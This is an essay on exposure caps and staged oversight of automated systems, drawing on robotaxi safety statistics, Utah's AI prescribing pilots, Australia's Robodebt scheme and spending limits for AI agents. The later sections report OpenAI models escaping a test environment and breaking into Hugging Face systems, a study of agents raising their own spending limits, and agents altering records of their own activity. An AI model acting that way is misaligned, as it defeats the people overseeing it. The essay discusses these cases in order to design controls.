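Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them arrives sooner. If human drivers have 50 injury crashes for every fatal one, a driverless fleet needs only 5.5 million miles without an injury crash to show that its injury crash rate is no higher than theirs.

In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, studied 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than they would expect from human drivers. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the company's more recent figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Differences this large make it likely that the cars also cause fewer deaths.

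Estimating deaths from injuries still assumes that software has roughly as many injury crashes per death as people do. A car that almost never hits anything in town but sometimes drives into freeway construction zones could have an excellent injury record and a high fatality rate. Waymo also compares its crashes with a benchmark for the same cities, which matters because raw counts can mislead. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California by 19 November 2026, but the company probably does most of the state's driverless driving.

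Simulation can test rare dangers without putting anyone at risk. In a 2021 paper, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is strong evidence about mistakes that people make but little evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because a set of crashes by human drivers is unlikely to include a car that stops on top of a pedestrian and then pulls over.

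California accepts data from simulation when a company applies to extend its permit, but still requires the road miles as well.

### How far to raise a cap

The rule of three can also help a regulator decide how far to raise a cap. After n clean miles, the rate of an event is probably below 3/n, so the next m miles should bring at most 3m/n events on average. If the regulator will accept L events in the next stage, then:

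**next stage = n × L / 3**

With L set at one, each stage can be a third as long as all the driving so far. Doubling the total at each stage requires setting L at three. A company that started with 50,000 clean miles would reach 275 million after 13 doublings, or after 30 stages with L at one.

For deaths, the formula is much too cautious at first, since nobody believes that a car with 50,000 clean miles might kill 60 people per million miles. Evidence from tests, simulations and milder crashes justifies larger early steps. The regulator still has to wait for the results of one stage before starting the next, whereas Zillow raised its offers based on results that were months old. New kinds of driving also need their own count of clean miles, because a clean record in town is weak evidence of safety on freeways.

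Delaying deployment can also lead to avoidable deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and Reason notes that human error causes most of these deaths. If robotaxis had half the human death rate, 90,000 of them would save about 27 lives a year on the mileage in the table, while 2,500 would save fewer than one. If they had twice the human rate, the larger fleet would cause 54 extra deaths a year and the smaller one about 1.5. The case for a high cap therefore depends on how quickly someone would stop an unsafe fleet.

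### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's AI office can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health's software prescribe acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that this was, according to the company, a first in the US. Patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history. The pilot covers eight topical medicines and lasts a year, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Doctors' supervision has three stages:

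1. For the first 100 patients, doctors approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them each week.
3. After that, a doctor checks a sample of at least 10% once a month.

Becker's described the sampling in the last stage as weekly, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it is monthly. The office also says that two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. Supervision loosens only if doctors have agreed with the software at least 95% of the time and the software has missed no "hard stops", which are reasons to refuse treatment, such as pregnancy.

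In Utah, passing the count lets the software do more without supervision, whereas an exposure cap would stop it there. In the first stage, doctors review every prescription before it reaches a patient. In the second, a week's worth can reach patients unreviewed, and in the third, doctors may never look at nine prescriptions out of ten. Suppose Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong. Ten patients would get the wrong treatment, and a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all of them.

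### What 100 or 500 clean cases prove

If the software makes no mistakes with its first 100 patients, the rule of three puts its error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a mistake, the bound is 0.6%. Reviewing this many patients is useful for finding common faults but is likely to miss rare harms. Software that was wrong for one patient in 20 would have less than a 1% chance of getting through the first 100 without a mistake. If one patient in 10,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in the first 500.

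The 95% agreement rule allows up to five disagreements in the first 100 cases. A system with a true disagreement rate of about 10% could still meet the rule one time in 20.

The number of relevant cases can also be much smaller than the total. Suppose three of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the software correctly refuses all three. Three trials are too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact formula puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 63%. Software that missed 63% of pregnant patients would still have a one-in-20 chance of catching all three.

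Utah has dealt with part of this problem in another pilot, where Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it must complete 250 in each group of medicines. If there were ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have given 25 cases in each, and even with no errors in those cases, a group's true error rate could have been as high as about 11%. With 250 error-free cases, that upper bound falls to 1.2%.

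Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those tests found no errors, that would put the error rate below 0.03%, provided the test cases resembled the patients who now use the app. Such tests have limits, as simulated driving does, and can't show how patients will react to the treatment.

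The main argument for loosening supervision so early is that the medicines' most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's software can't prescribe pills, and it has to refuse or refer patients with severe acne. Utah has thus limited how severe a single mistake can be, which California's cap on Cruise's fleet could not do. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, still says that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own, and he doubts that they can meet the standards doctors do.

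Utah requires more evidence for riskier drugs. Legion Health's AI refills prescriptions and must check for suicidal thoughts and mania. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the AI's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

A severe reaction acts as a loss trigger. Companies must report it within 24 hours, and the software must then stop prescribing by itself until doctors are again reviewing every case. Utah could add an exposure cap by making the software stop after every 1,000 prescriptions until a doctor had checked the sample. Nolla would then have to pause if the doctor fell behind.

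## Robodebt and harm that a total does not capture

Utah is loosening supervision of its prescribing software in stages, but Australia's government moved much faster when it automated the recovery of welfare debts. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, it wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money between 2015 and 2019. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in her overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). No exposure cap is known to have applied. A cap could have spared many of the people wrongly accused, but only if the reviewers had looked for the right fault and had the power to act on it.

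### How averaging created debts

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually has only an annual total from each employer. For years, the Department of Human Services compared these totals with its own earnings records. When they differed, staff could check the file, contact the person and require the employer to supply payroll records.

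Robodebt moved the burden of proof to benefit recipients. The department wrote to them and told them to explain the difference online, sometimes for income they had earned five years earlier, although its website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. If someone did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the period of employment, which employers often gave as the whole tax year. The software treated the average as the person's real income, calculated how much benefit they should have received and issued a demand for the rest, often with a 10% penalty.

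Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. While claiming, they correctly report that they earn nothing. The software spreads the money over all 26 fortnights:

**A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight**

If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and nobody who earns A$1,000 can claim it, the software calculates a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, for a person who owes nothing. The penalty raises the bill to A$7,150.

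*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes a real case much like this one. Richard Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government agencies, and Centrelink is the department's benefits programme. A woman he calls Ms H stopped work in November 2010 and then claimed benefits. The software spread her pay over the whole tax year and produced a debt of A$5,874.53. The department had confirmed with her employer in December 2010 that she had left, but a debt collector demanded the money six years later. Staff eventually cut the debt to zero.

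Irregular pay is common among people who move in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, who gave an expert report to the Royal Commission, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that pay varied from one pay period to the next for about 53% of Australia's casual workers.

### What the pilots measured

Before Robodebt, the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year but investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, because it lacked the staff to check the rest. The staff shortage worked as a rate limit, much as a shortage of builders slowed Zillow's buying. Automation removed that limit, and from September 2016 the department sent out about 20,000 letters a week, roughly 52 times the old pace.

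It had started with smaller numbers.

| Stage | Cases | Who calculated the debts |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots, 2015 | 1,000, then 1,600 | Staff |
| Interim phase, from July 2015 | 100,000 | Staff, using averages if people did not reply |
| Limited online release, July 2016 | About 1,000 | Mostly software |
| Full online release, September 2016 | About 20,000 a week | Mostly software |

None of these numbers worked as a cap, because each stage could begin without a review of the previous one. The Royal Commission found that the department launched the full version without properly evaluating either the pilots or the manual phase.

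The pilots had produced some warnings. Only 40% of people made contact after the first letter, so the department could expect to use averaging for most of the rest. By the time it wrote up the results, its review officers had decided eight appeals and changed the outcome in seven, though most of those changes corrected slight miscalculations. The appeal rate of about 2% was lower than usual, but people who had not received a letter were unlikely to appeal.

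The early stages were also a poor guide to the later ones. In the interim phase, everyone who responded spoke to a member of staff, who could listen to an explanation and correct the record. The 100,000 cases in that phase were also the most likely to involve a real overpayment. The software then processed weaker cases with less help from staff.

By 27 January 2017, about four months after the full release, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging. A cap on the number of debts would have started counting late, because people had at least 21 days to reply to a letter and the department could send 60,000 letters before the software issued its first debt. To limit how many people it troubled, the department would have needed a cap that counted letters.

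### Debts that matched the formula

A reviewer who recalculated a sample of debts from the same annual figures would have got the same results and reported no errors. The software applied its formula correctly, but the formula was wrong because it relied on annual figures, while the law based entitlement on what people actually earned each fortnight.

Glenn partly made this mistake. He warned that incomplete information could make a debt too high, but he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. He also noted that about 20% of cases ended without a debt, similar to the old manual system. We can learn little from this comparison about people who never replied, because the software could give them a debt without anyone checking it.

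Suppose 100 people receive letters, 40 reply, and 20 of those prove that they owe nothing. The share of cases found to have no debt is 20%, but half the people who replied owed nothing. If the same is true of the 60 who did not reply, another 30 people have false debts that the 20% does not include.

Reviewers could have found such debts by asking employers for payroll records, as the department used to do. In this example, a sample of 50 people who had not replied would include about 25 who owed nothing. Glenn suggested testing a large sample that included people who had not replied. The department told him it had not estimated how many debts were too high or too low.

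Averaging could also make a debt too low. Someone who earned A$13,000 during six months on benefits and hid it, then did not work for the other six months, would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight instead of A$1,000. If these errors roughly balanced the false debts, the total could look correct even though most of the individual debts were wrong.

Payroll records would not have settled whether a debt was lawful, and a reviewer without legal training might never have thought to ask. A debt could be the right size even though the department had lacked the evidence to demand it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over exactly the same period.

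### Losses that one person bears

The retailer in the earlier example can add up its wrongful refunds because the same business pays for all of them. False welfare debts fall on different people, and undercharging one person does not help another whom the department has overcharged.

Glenn describes a woman, Ms C, whose debt staff cut from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55. She told a minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the inquiry found that Robodebt had caused at least three known suicides.

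For a debt of A$4,000, s in the earlier loss bound would have to include the loss of a job or a life, which no sum of money can properly represent. A cap on the number of debts, like the limit on Cruise's fleet, would not reduce the harm each debt could do.

A defender of caps could reply that a cap would reduce the number of people harmed and make it easier to put things right for them. The first point is correct. A committee of the Australian Senate estimated in *Accountability and justice* (2022) that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion of illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. If the government had abandoned it in January 2017, when the Royal Commission thought its faults had become apparent, as many as 330,000 of them might have avoided these debts.

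Redress would have been easier too. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, staff would have needed more than 21 years to recheck 433,000. The government instead announced in 2020 that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 for each of the 400,000 people in the settlement.

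The claimants challenged that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, although the commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up, as SBS reported. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A judge approved this on 23 June 2026 as part of a A$548.5 million settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The A$475 million averages A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which apparently includes the debts it wrote off.

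The dispute continued after that. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the case's funder had appealed. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a planned law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests. Without an exemption, a payout could reduce the benefits of someone who still relied on them.

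Even so, having few victims does not guarantee that they get quick redress, and compensation cannot undo a death. Ms H needed three and a half months and repeated contact with the department to clear a single debt. If the scheme had stopped after 1,000 cases, there might have been no class action or public inquiry to help the people already affected.

The department therefore needed to protect each person before a debt took effect, as well as limit the total. It could have required payroll evidence for every debt and kept debt collectors away until a staff member had spoken to the person. It excluded people with recorded vulnerabilities from the fully automated process, but none was recorded for Ms C.

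### The pause in January 2017

Public criticism, rather than a cap, led to a pause in Robodebt and an outside review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the department paused the system in January 2017, after weeks of press reports about false debts. In April the Ombudsman found that the system complied with the law and government policy. The department restarted the system and kept using income averages for more than two years.

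The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Its officials first gave the Ombudsman a newer opinion that supported the scheme. When his office pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 document and falsely said that the scheme had changed since then.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

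The Royal Commission also blamed Glenn, who could have tried to get the legal question resolved, or at least published the passage his office had drafted about it. It found that his investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Ministers and officials later cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

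The earlier C/p result does not account for a failed review making later criticism less likely to succeed, as happened here. The Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018, but the department persuaded the office to leave it out of its next report. In that report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations.

### Who could stop the scheme

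Other reviewers found the fault but could not stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to government decisions, ruled in several cases that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, which made the wider problem easier to ignore. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice concluded that the practice was not permissible. Officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

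The government had a strong reason to continue Robodebt, since it expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. JPMorgan's managers also let trading continue after breaches of the bank's limits, but the bank bore the losses itself. Most of the early harm from Robodebt fell on the people who were told they owed debts.

Two court cases in 2019 forced a change. In the first, the department recalculated the claimant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on income averaging. But it also sought the Solicitor-General's advice, which led it to settle the second case and accept a court declaration that averaged income could not prove a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop issuing debts based on averaged income alone.

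Under a cap that only the Solicitor-General could release, the government would have needed the Solicitor-General's advice to continue Robodebt. Instead, critics had to force the government to stop. The choice of reviewer matters because in 2017 the department could restart the system with the Ombudsman's approval and without a ruling on its legality.

The Royal Commission recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they require a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since adopted the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. These changes should make it harder to mislead a reviewer. The Royal Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not recommend giving it the power to stop them.

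## AI agents with limits on spending, actions and running time

A lawyer could have found the fault in the Robodebt software by reading the one formula it applied to every case. An AI agent has no such formula, because it runs on a large language model (LLM) that chooses each step as the work goes along. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with tools such as a browser or a payment account, observes the result and plans again. People now let agents trade, shop and buy advertising, often with a limit on how much an agent may spend or do.

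### How small actions add up

Each step an agent takes can be valid on its own. Suppose a company lets its agent give any unhappy customer a £10 voucher. One voucher is good service, but if word spreads that anyone who complains gets one, the agent could give away 5,000 in a weekend, worth £50,000. It would not have broken its instructions, and a manager who checked the vouchers one at a time would approve them all.

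An agent's own running costs can grow in the same way. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, gives the example of a model that rereads a growing record at every turn. The first turn costs about $0.001 and the hundredth about $0.50. If the cost rises steadily, the session costs about $25, half of it from the last 30 turns. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes OWASP's warning that each request "stays individually within budget" while the total across many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars.

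The same article describes a simulation by the security company Forcepoint. A research agent consulted a source designed to keep suggesting new topics, and made 500 paid look-ups before the demonstration's built-in cap stopped it. With a limit on calls and an automatic stop, the agent made one look-up. Forcepoint has not seen this happen outside a simulation.

An agent can run up a high bill even when nothing is wrong. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) cites research in which runs of the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold in their use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A cap at five times the cost of the cheapest run would stop some agents that were working normally.

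### What the limits restrict

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, classifies spending limits by where a system enforces them and how detailed the rules can be. Sorting limits by what they restrict is more useful for seeing how much an agent can risk in total.

| What the limit restricts | Example | What can still add up |
|---|---|---|
| One action | $100 per trade | The number of trades |
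| A period | $1,000 in 24 hours | The total over many days |
| One task | 200 tool calls | The number of tasks |
| Running time | Two hours of work | The amount done each hour, and the number of sessions |
| One permission | $1,000 before the permission runs out | The number of permissions |
| Visible loss | A stop after a 5% loss | Losses that nobody has found yet |

The limit per permission comes closest to an exposure cap, but only if a person has to grant each new permission. The limit per period is a rate limit, and the limit on visible loss is a loss trigger.

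All these limits can block useful work. In an experiment in *APEX* (2026), a spending policy for agents that buy online services cut total spending by 27.3%, or about $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. *APEX* treats the blocked requests as the policy working as intended, but the policy blocked them for exceeding the budget, which is weak evidence of whether they were worth paying for.

### Coinbase's controls for trading agents

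On 11 November 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced three controls for customers who let AI agents trade for them, as PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports. Customers can limit the size of each trade and the total traded over 24 hours. They can also set an "auto-stop", which halts the agent's trading if the portfolio falls by more than a chosen percentage. Trading stays off until the customer turns it back on in the Coinbase app.

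The Paypers, a payments news site, gives a $100 limit per trade and a 5% auto-stop as examples. A customer with a $5,000 portfolio might choose these settings and a 24-hour limit of $1,000.

| Control | Most the agent could trade in 30 days if this were the only control |
|---|---|
| $100 per trade | No maximum, because it can place any number of trades |
| $1,000 in 24 hours | $30,000 |
| Stop after a 5% loss | No maximum while the portfolio stays above the threshold |

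The 24-hour limit is the only limit on a month's trading, and the total can reach $60,000 after two months without anyone looking at it. Coinbase applies the limit to a rolling 24-hour period, so an agent can't use two days' allowances around midnight. The limit doesn't cover orders that close a position, which is sensible because a customer whose agent has bought too much will want it to be able to sell. Coinbase imposes no default limits, so an agent has none unless the customer sets them.

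The auto-stop is more useful here than a loss trigger would be for refunds or loans, because most trading losses show up in market prices within seconds. The auto-stop is slow to catch small, steady losses. If fees and poor prices cost 0.4% of every order and the market is otherwise flat, the agent loses $4 a day and would place $62,500 of orders over about two months before the loss reached 5%. In a sudden crash, the auto-stop prevents new trades, but the customer still owns whatever the agent has already bought.

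Coinbase could build a true exposure cap from these parts. The agent would stop trading after placing, say, $5,000 of orders, whether it had made or lost money, and would resume only when the customer turned trading back on. If the agent traded at full pace, the customer would have to review it every five days.

Customers can already limit the loss itself by creating a separate portfolio for the agent and funding it only with what they are willing to risk, as Coinbase advises. This portfolio can hold only cryptocurrency bought outright, so an agent given $5,000 can trade it many times but can't lose more than that. When Coinbase launched the service in June, it compared an agent's limits to a gift card, and the separate portfolio fits that description best. The customer can review the agent's trades each time the agent needs more money.

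This arrangement does not cover payments for market data, which agents can buy from the customer's main balance for up to 5 USDC (about $5) per purchase. Coinbase warns that telling an agent its total research budget does not make Coinbase's servers enforce it.

### Time and work limits at US banks

Several US banks now limit how long their own agents can run and how much work they can do, according to a Reuters report from November 2026 carried by Hindustan Times. The only evidence for each limit is one unnamed source, and no figures are public. It is unclear whether an agent that reaches a limit can restart itself, so we can't tell whether either limit caps a bank's exposure.

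The banks acted after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. No bank had suffered a similar incident.

A time limit is easy to enforce but, like the time limits in US weapons policy, it only roughly limits the harm an agent can do before review. In two hours, an agent that moves ten files a minute can misplace 1,200, and one that moves 1,000 a minute can misplace 120,000.

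Stopping an agent can also leave work half done. One source told Reuters that banks were testing backup processes for lending, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they had to shut an agent down. An agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). Before letting an agent resume, a reviewer therefore needs a record of its completed actions, preferably from the bank's own systems.

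### Spending mandates

AP2 is a protocol for payments by AI agents. A user can sign a mandate, a digital permission, and leave the agent to shop within its terms. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification lists terms a mandate may include, such as permitted sellers, a maximum for each payment, a range of dates and a budget.

The budget works as a cap on total spending. A payment passes only if:

**requested payment + all earlier payments under the mandate ≤ budget**

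The running total of spending doesn't reset, so an agent with a $1,000 budget that makes $200 payments has to stop after five, whether it makes them in an hour or over a year. The budget is optional, and a mandate without one can still cap total spending by limiting both the size and the number of payments. For example, twelve payments of at most $200 each can't exceed $2,400.

When the budget runs out, the user has to approve another mandate and can first check what the agent bought under the old one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the approval screen to run on conventional software, without an LLM. However, the agent drafts the terms shown on the screen, so a user who approves them without reading may grant more than they intended.

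Developers also have to check the units. The specification gives payments in cents, so 27999 means $279.99, but it gives its example budget as 1000.00. Software that treated a budget in cents as dollars would allow 100 times the intended spending. The Citigroup trader made a similar mistake by entering a sum of money as a number of units.

Replacing an agent's mandate can accidentally reset its recorded spending to zero. The payments company Dakota says its customers once had to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change a limit, which gave the agent a fresh budget. If an agent had spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raised the limit to $20,000, the agent could spend a total of $29,000 that month. Dakota now carries over the amount already spent, so the agent would have $11,000 left.

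### A risk budget for advertising

Advertising agents can spend money long before anyone knows whether the ads worked. Evgeny Popov, a media executive, proposes a "risk budget" to deal with this delay in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?* (October 2026), an opinion piece in the trade publication AdExchanger. The article reports no trial of the idea.

In Popov's example, a brand gives an agent $200,000, and the agent starts moving $1,000 an hour into a new mix of ads. The first usable sales figures take 48 hours to arrive, by which time the agent has committed $48,000. A risk budget of $12,000 would stop spending on the new mix after 12 hours. The agent could then spend more on it only if the results met a standard everyone had agreed on beforehand or someone gave new approval. If the evidence came late, the spending would stay paused.

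The new mix would then be paused for 36 of the 48 hours. The agent could avoid the pause by spending $250 an hour on the new mix from the start and keeping the rest of the money in the old mix. But a quarter of the spending produces roughly a quarter of the sales data, which makes the margin of error about twice as wide. If the result is too uncertain to meet the standard, the brand has to wait longer or approve another $12,000.

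Popov adds that the agent must not be able to raise the cap, or to reset the count by moving money to a new channel or a second agent. The brand should also count all untested changes together. Otherwise, an agent that changed its audience, bids and channels, with $12,000 for each, could put $36,000 at risk.

The vendor that runs the agent may resist the brand's limit. Popov points out that a vendor paid a share of the spending earns less every time its agent pauses, so it has a reason to argue for a high limit.

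### Choosing a unit when the harm is not money

A company can easily add up what an agent spends, but many agents can also leak data, delete files or give bad advice. To cap these harms, the company first has to decide what to count.

The number of steps is a poor basis for a cap. Wang et al. describe an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague for a file location. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes, and only two of them changed anything outside the agent. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, then sent its question to the wrong person. Harmless waiting would have used up most of a cap on steps.

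Counting changes to outside systems would work better, with a separate count for each kind of harm. The agent might stop after it had deleted 20 files or advised 50 people, whichever came first. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that runs LLM agents with similar limits on tokens, tool calls and dollars, and ends the run when the agent reaches any of the three.

To limit leaks, a company should count each record toward the limit when the agent reads it, at least if the agent can also send messages, because the company may never find out about the leak itself. A US rule similarly requires brokers to count orders before they become trades. Advice should also count when a person receives it, before anyone knows whether they followed it.

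These counts still give a home address and a medical history the same weight. The company could count one medical record as 50 ordinary ones, but the figure would be a guess, and JPMorgan's losses show what can happen when a limit relies on a bad estimate of risk. A separate, much lower limit for medical records would be safer.

### One act that cannot be undone

An agent capped at 20 deletions can still delete a company's only copy of a database in a single action. A cap on the total does not limit how much harm one event can do, whether it is a deletion or a serious accident involving one driverless car.

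The company needs other controls for such acts. It can withhold the necessary access, as Coinbase does by giving agents no tool for withdrawing a customer's money. It can also require a person's approval. In *Concordat*, the model can request a step that needs approval, but only the designated approver can decide. A list of dangerous acts will probably miss some, so it is safer to list what the agent may do alone and require approval for everything else.

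Making actions reversible also reduces the possible loss. If deleted files remain recoverable for 30 days and reviews happen every week, the reviewer can restore them. This lowers s, the largest loss per unit of exposure in the earlier loss bound.

Restoring the agent itself is often not enough. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs and concluded that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A reviewer who restores the files but lets the agent resume with the same plan may have to restore them again.

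### Several agents under one limit

If a company runs ten agents, each with its own $1,000 cap, they can spend $10,000 in total before a review. The number of agents can grow during a task, because agents can hand parts of their work to other agents.

*Concordat* splits the budget between agents. If an agent with $100 gives another agent $30, it has $70 left, and the two can still spend only $100 between them. The first version accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed over minus $30 would have ended up with $130. The developers fixed this in the next version.

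*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and suggests a way to catch some errors of this kind before a program runs. In its design, the programming language rejects any code that tries to spend the same budget twice. The paper acknowledges that code with permission to create budgets can still make a new one.

Even a single agent with several limits can spend more than one of them alone would allow. Dakota lets customers set a limit for each payee and another for the agent as a whole. If a customer sets only the payee limits, at $500 each, an agent that pays 40 suppliers can spend $20,000. *AESP* (2026) proposes a protocol for agent payments in which an agent can have several policies and may make any payment that one of them allows. A forgotten emergency policy with a high limit could therefore override a strict everyday one. The protocol requires a person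 to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions, which gives someone a chance to notice the risk.

A company can keep one count for all its own agents, but it has less control once they deal with outsiders. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents from different organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach. The current version of AP2 does not cover agents passing mandates to one another. A customer whose agent trades through three exchanges has three separate 24-hour limits, and no exchange can see what the agent does on the other two, so the customer has to divide the total between them in advance.

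### More stops than reviewers can handle

Suppose a company has 200 agents, each of which reaches its cap three times a day, and a proper review takes ten minutes. The reviews would take 100 hours a day. If the company has eight reviewers who can each concentrate for six hours a day, they can do only 48 hours of review. The company must then leave more than half the agents waiting or cut each review to less than five minutes.

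Hurried reviews catch fewer faults. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. It also argues that regular use of AI can weaken the skills a reviewer needs to spot the AI's mistakes, so even a well-rested reviewer may become less reliable over time. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

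Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, suggests limiting the work that reaches reviewers in the first place. Reviewers can keep up only if:

**number of items × time needed for each ≤ reviewers' available time**

Naito would estimate the time from features that software can count, such as the pages and references in a patent application. The software wouldn't judge the application's quality, because that would need either a reviewer's time or an AI whose judgment might be wrong.

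The company can apply the same rule to its agents. Each one needs half an hour of review a day, so 48 hours of daily review is enough for 96 agents. The company can work this out without knowing which agents are reliable. If it wants to run all 200, it can hire more reviewers, or raise the caps and accept more risk.

Hiring more reviewers may relieve a shortage only briefly. In Naito's model, if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. In simulations, limiting the flow of work delayed it by a median of three years more than expanding review alone. These results rest on assumed figures and concern institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. A company has less excuse for a shortage because it chooses how many agents to run.

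When reviewers fall behind, an agent that has reached its exposure cap stays stopped until someone reviews it, so the backlog delays work but doesn't add to the exposure. The danger is that managers under pressure will tell reviewers to release agents unchecked.

Reviewers with limited time also have to choose what to examine. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of choosing 144 answers to check from a set of 720, half of which were deliberately wrong. When the answers most likely to be wrong were chosen, almost all of those checked were wrong, but only about 43 could be corrected directly from the available evidence. When the choice also took into account how serious and how correctable each error was, the number that could be corrected this way rose to about 102.

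The method suits a reviewer who wants to fix as many answers as possible, but a reviewer deciding whether to release an agent also needs to know about faults that are hard to fix. In the main test, the method left unchecked all 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. A reviewer who uses it should also check a random sample of answers.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

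In *I-HITL* (2026), researchers tested whether AI agents would raise their own spending limits when these conflicted with a user's request.

An agent could try to get around its spending limit without having a hostile goal. It looks for ways to complete a task, and it can treat the limit as one more obstacle, like a broken link or a missing file. If the agent can change its limit or approve a change, the limit holds only as long as the agent makes good decisions, so it doesn't protect against the bad decisions it is meant to contain.

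Coinbase enforces its limits on its own servers, where the agent can't alter them. According to The Paypers, customers change the settings through an account protected by a password and two-factor authentication. The agent can read its limits and plan its work around them.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) likewise argues that fixed limits belong as close as possible to the wallet that holds the money. Every payment then has to pass the same check, whichever agent requested it. This would avoid the gap at the broker Instinet, where orders sent by one route escaped the limit.

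Written instructions are a weaker safeguard than limits. A source in the Reuters report said the July incident had shown that instructions alone may not prevent unwanted actions. US banks are also separating activity records from their agents so that the agents can't alter evidence. An agent that could edit the count of its own actions could exceed its limit without changing it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

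Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, although the Act's duties for these systems do not apply yet. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, and intervene or override its output. Article 14 does not set an amount of money or a number of decisions after which a system must stop, so a company could comply by supervising continuously without a cap.

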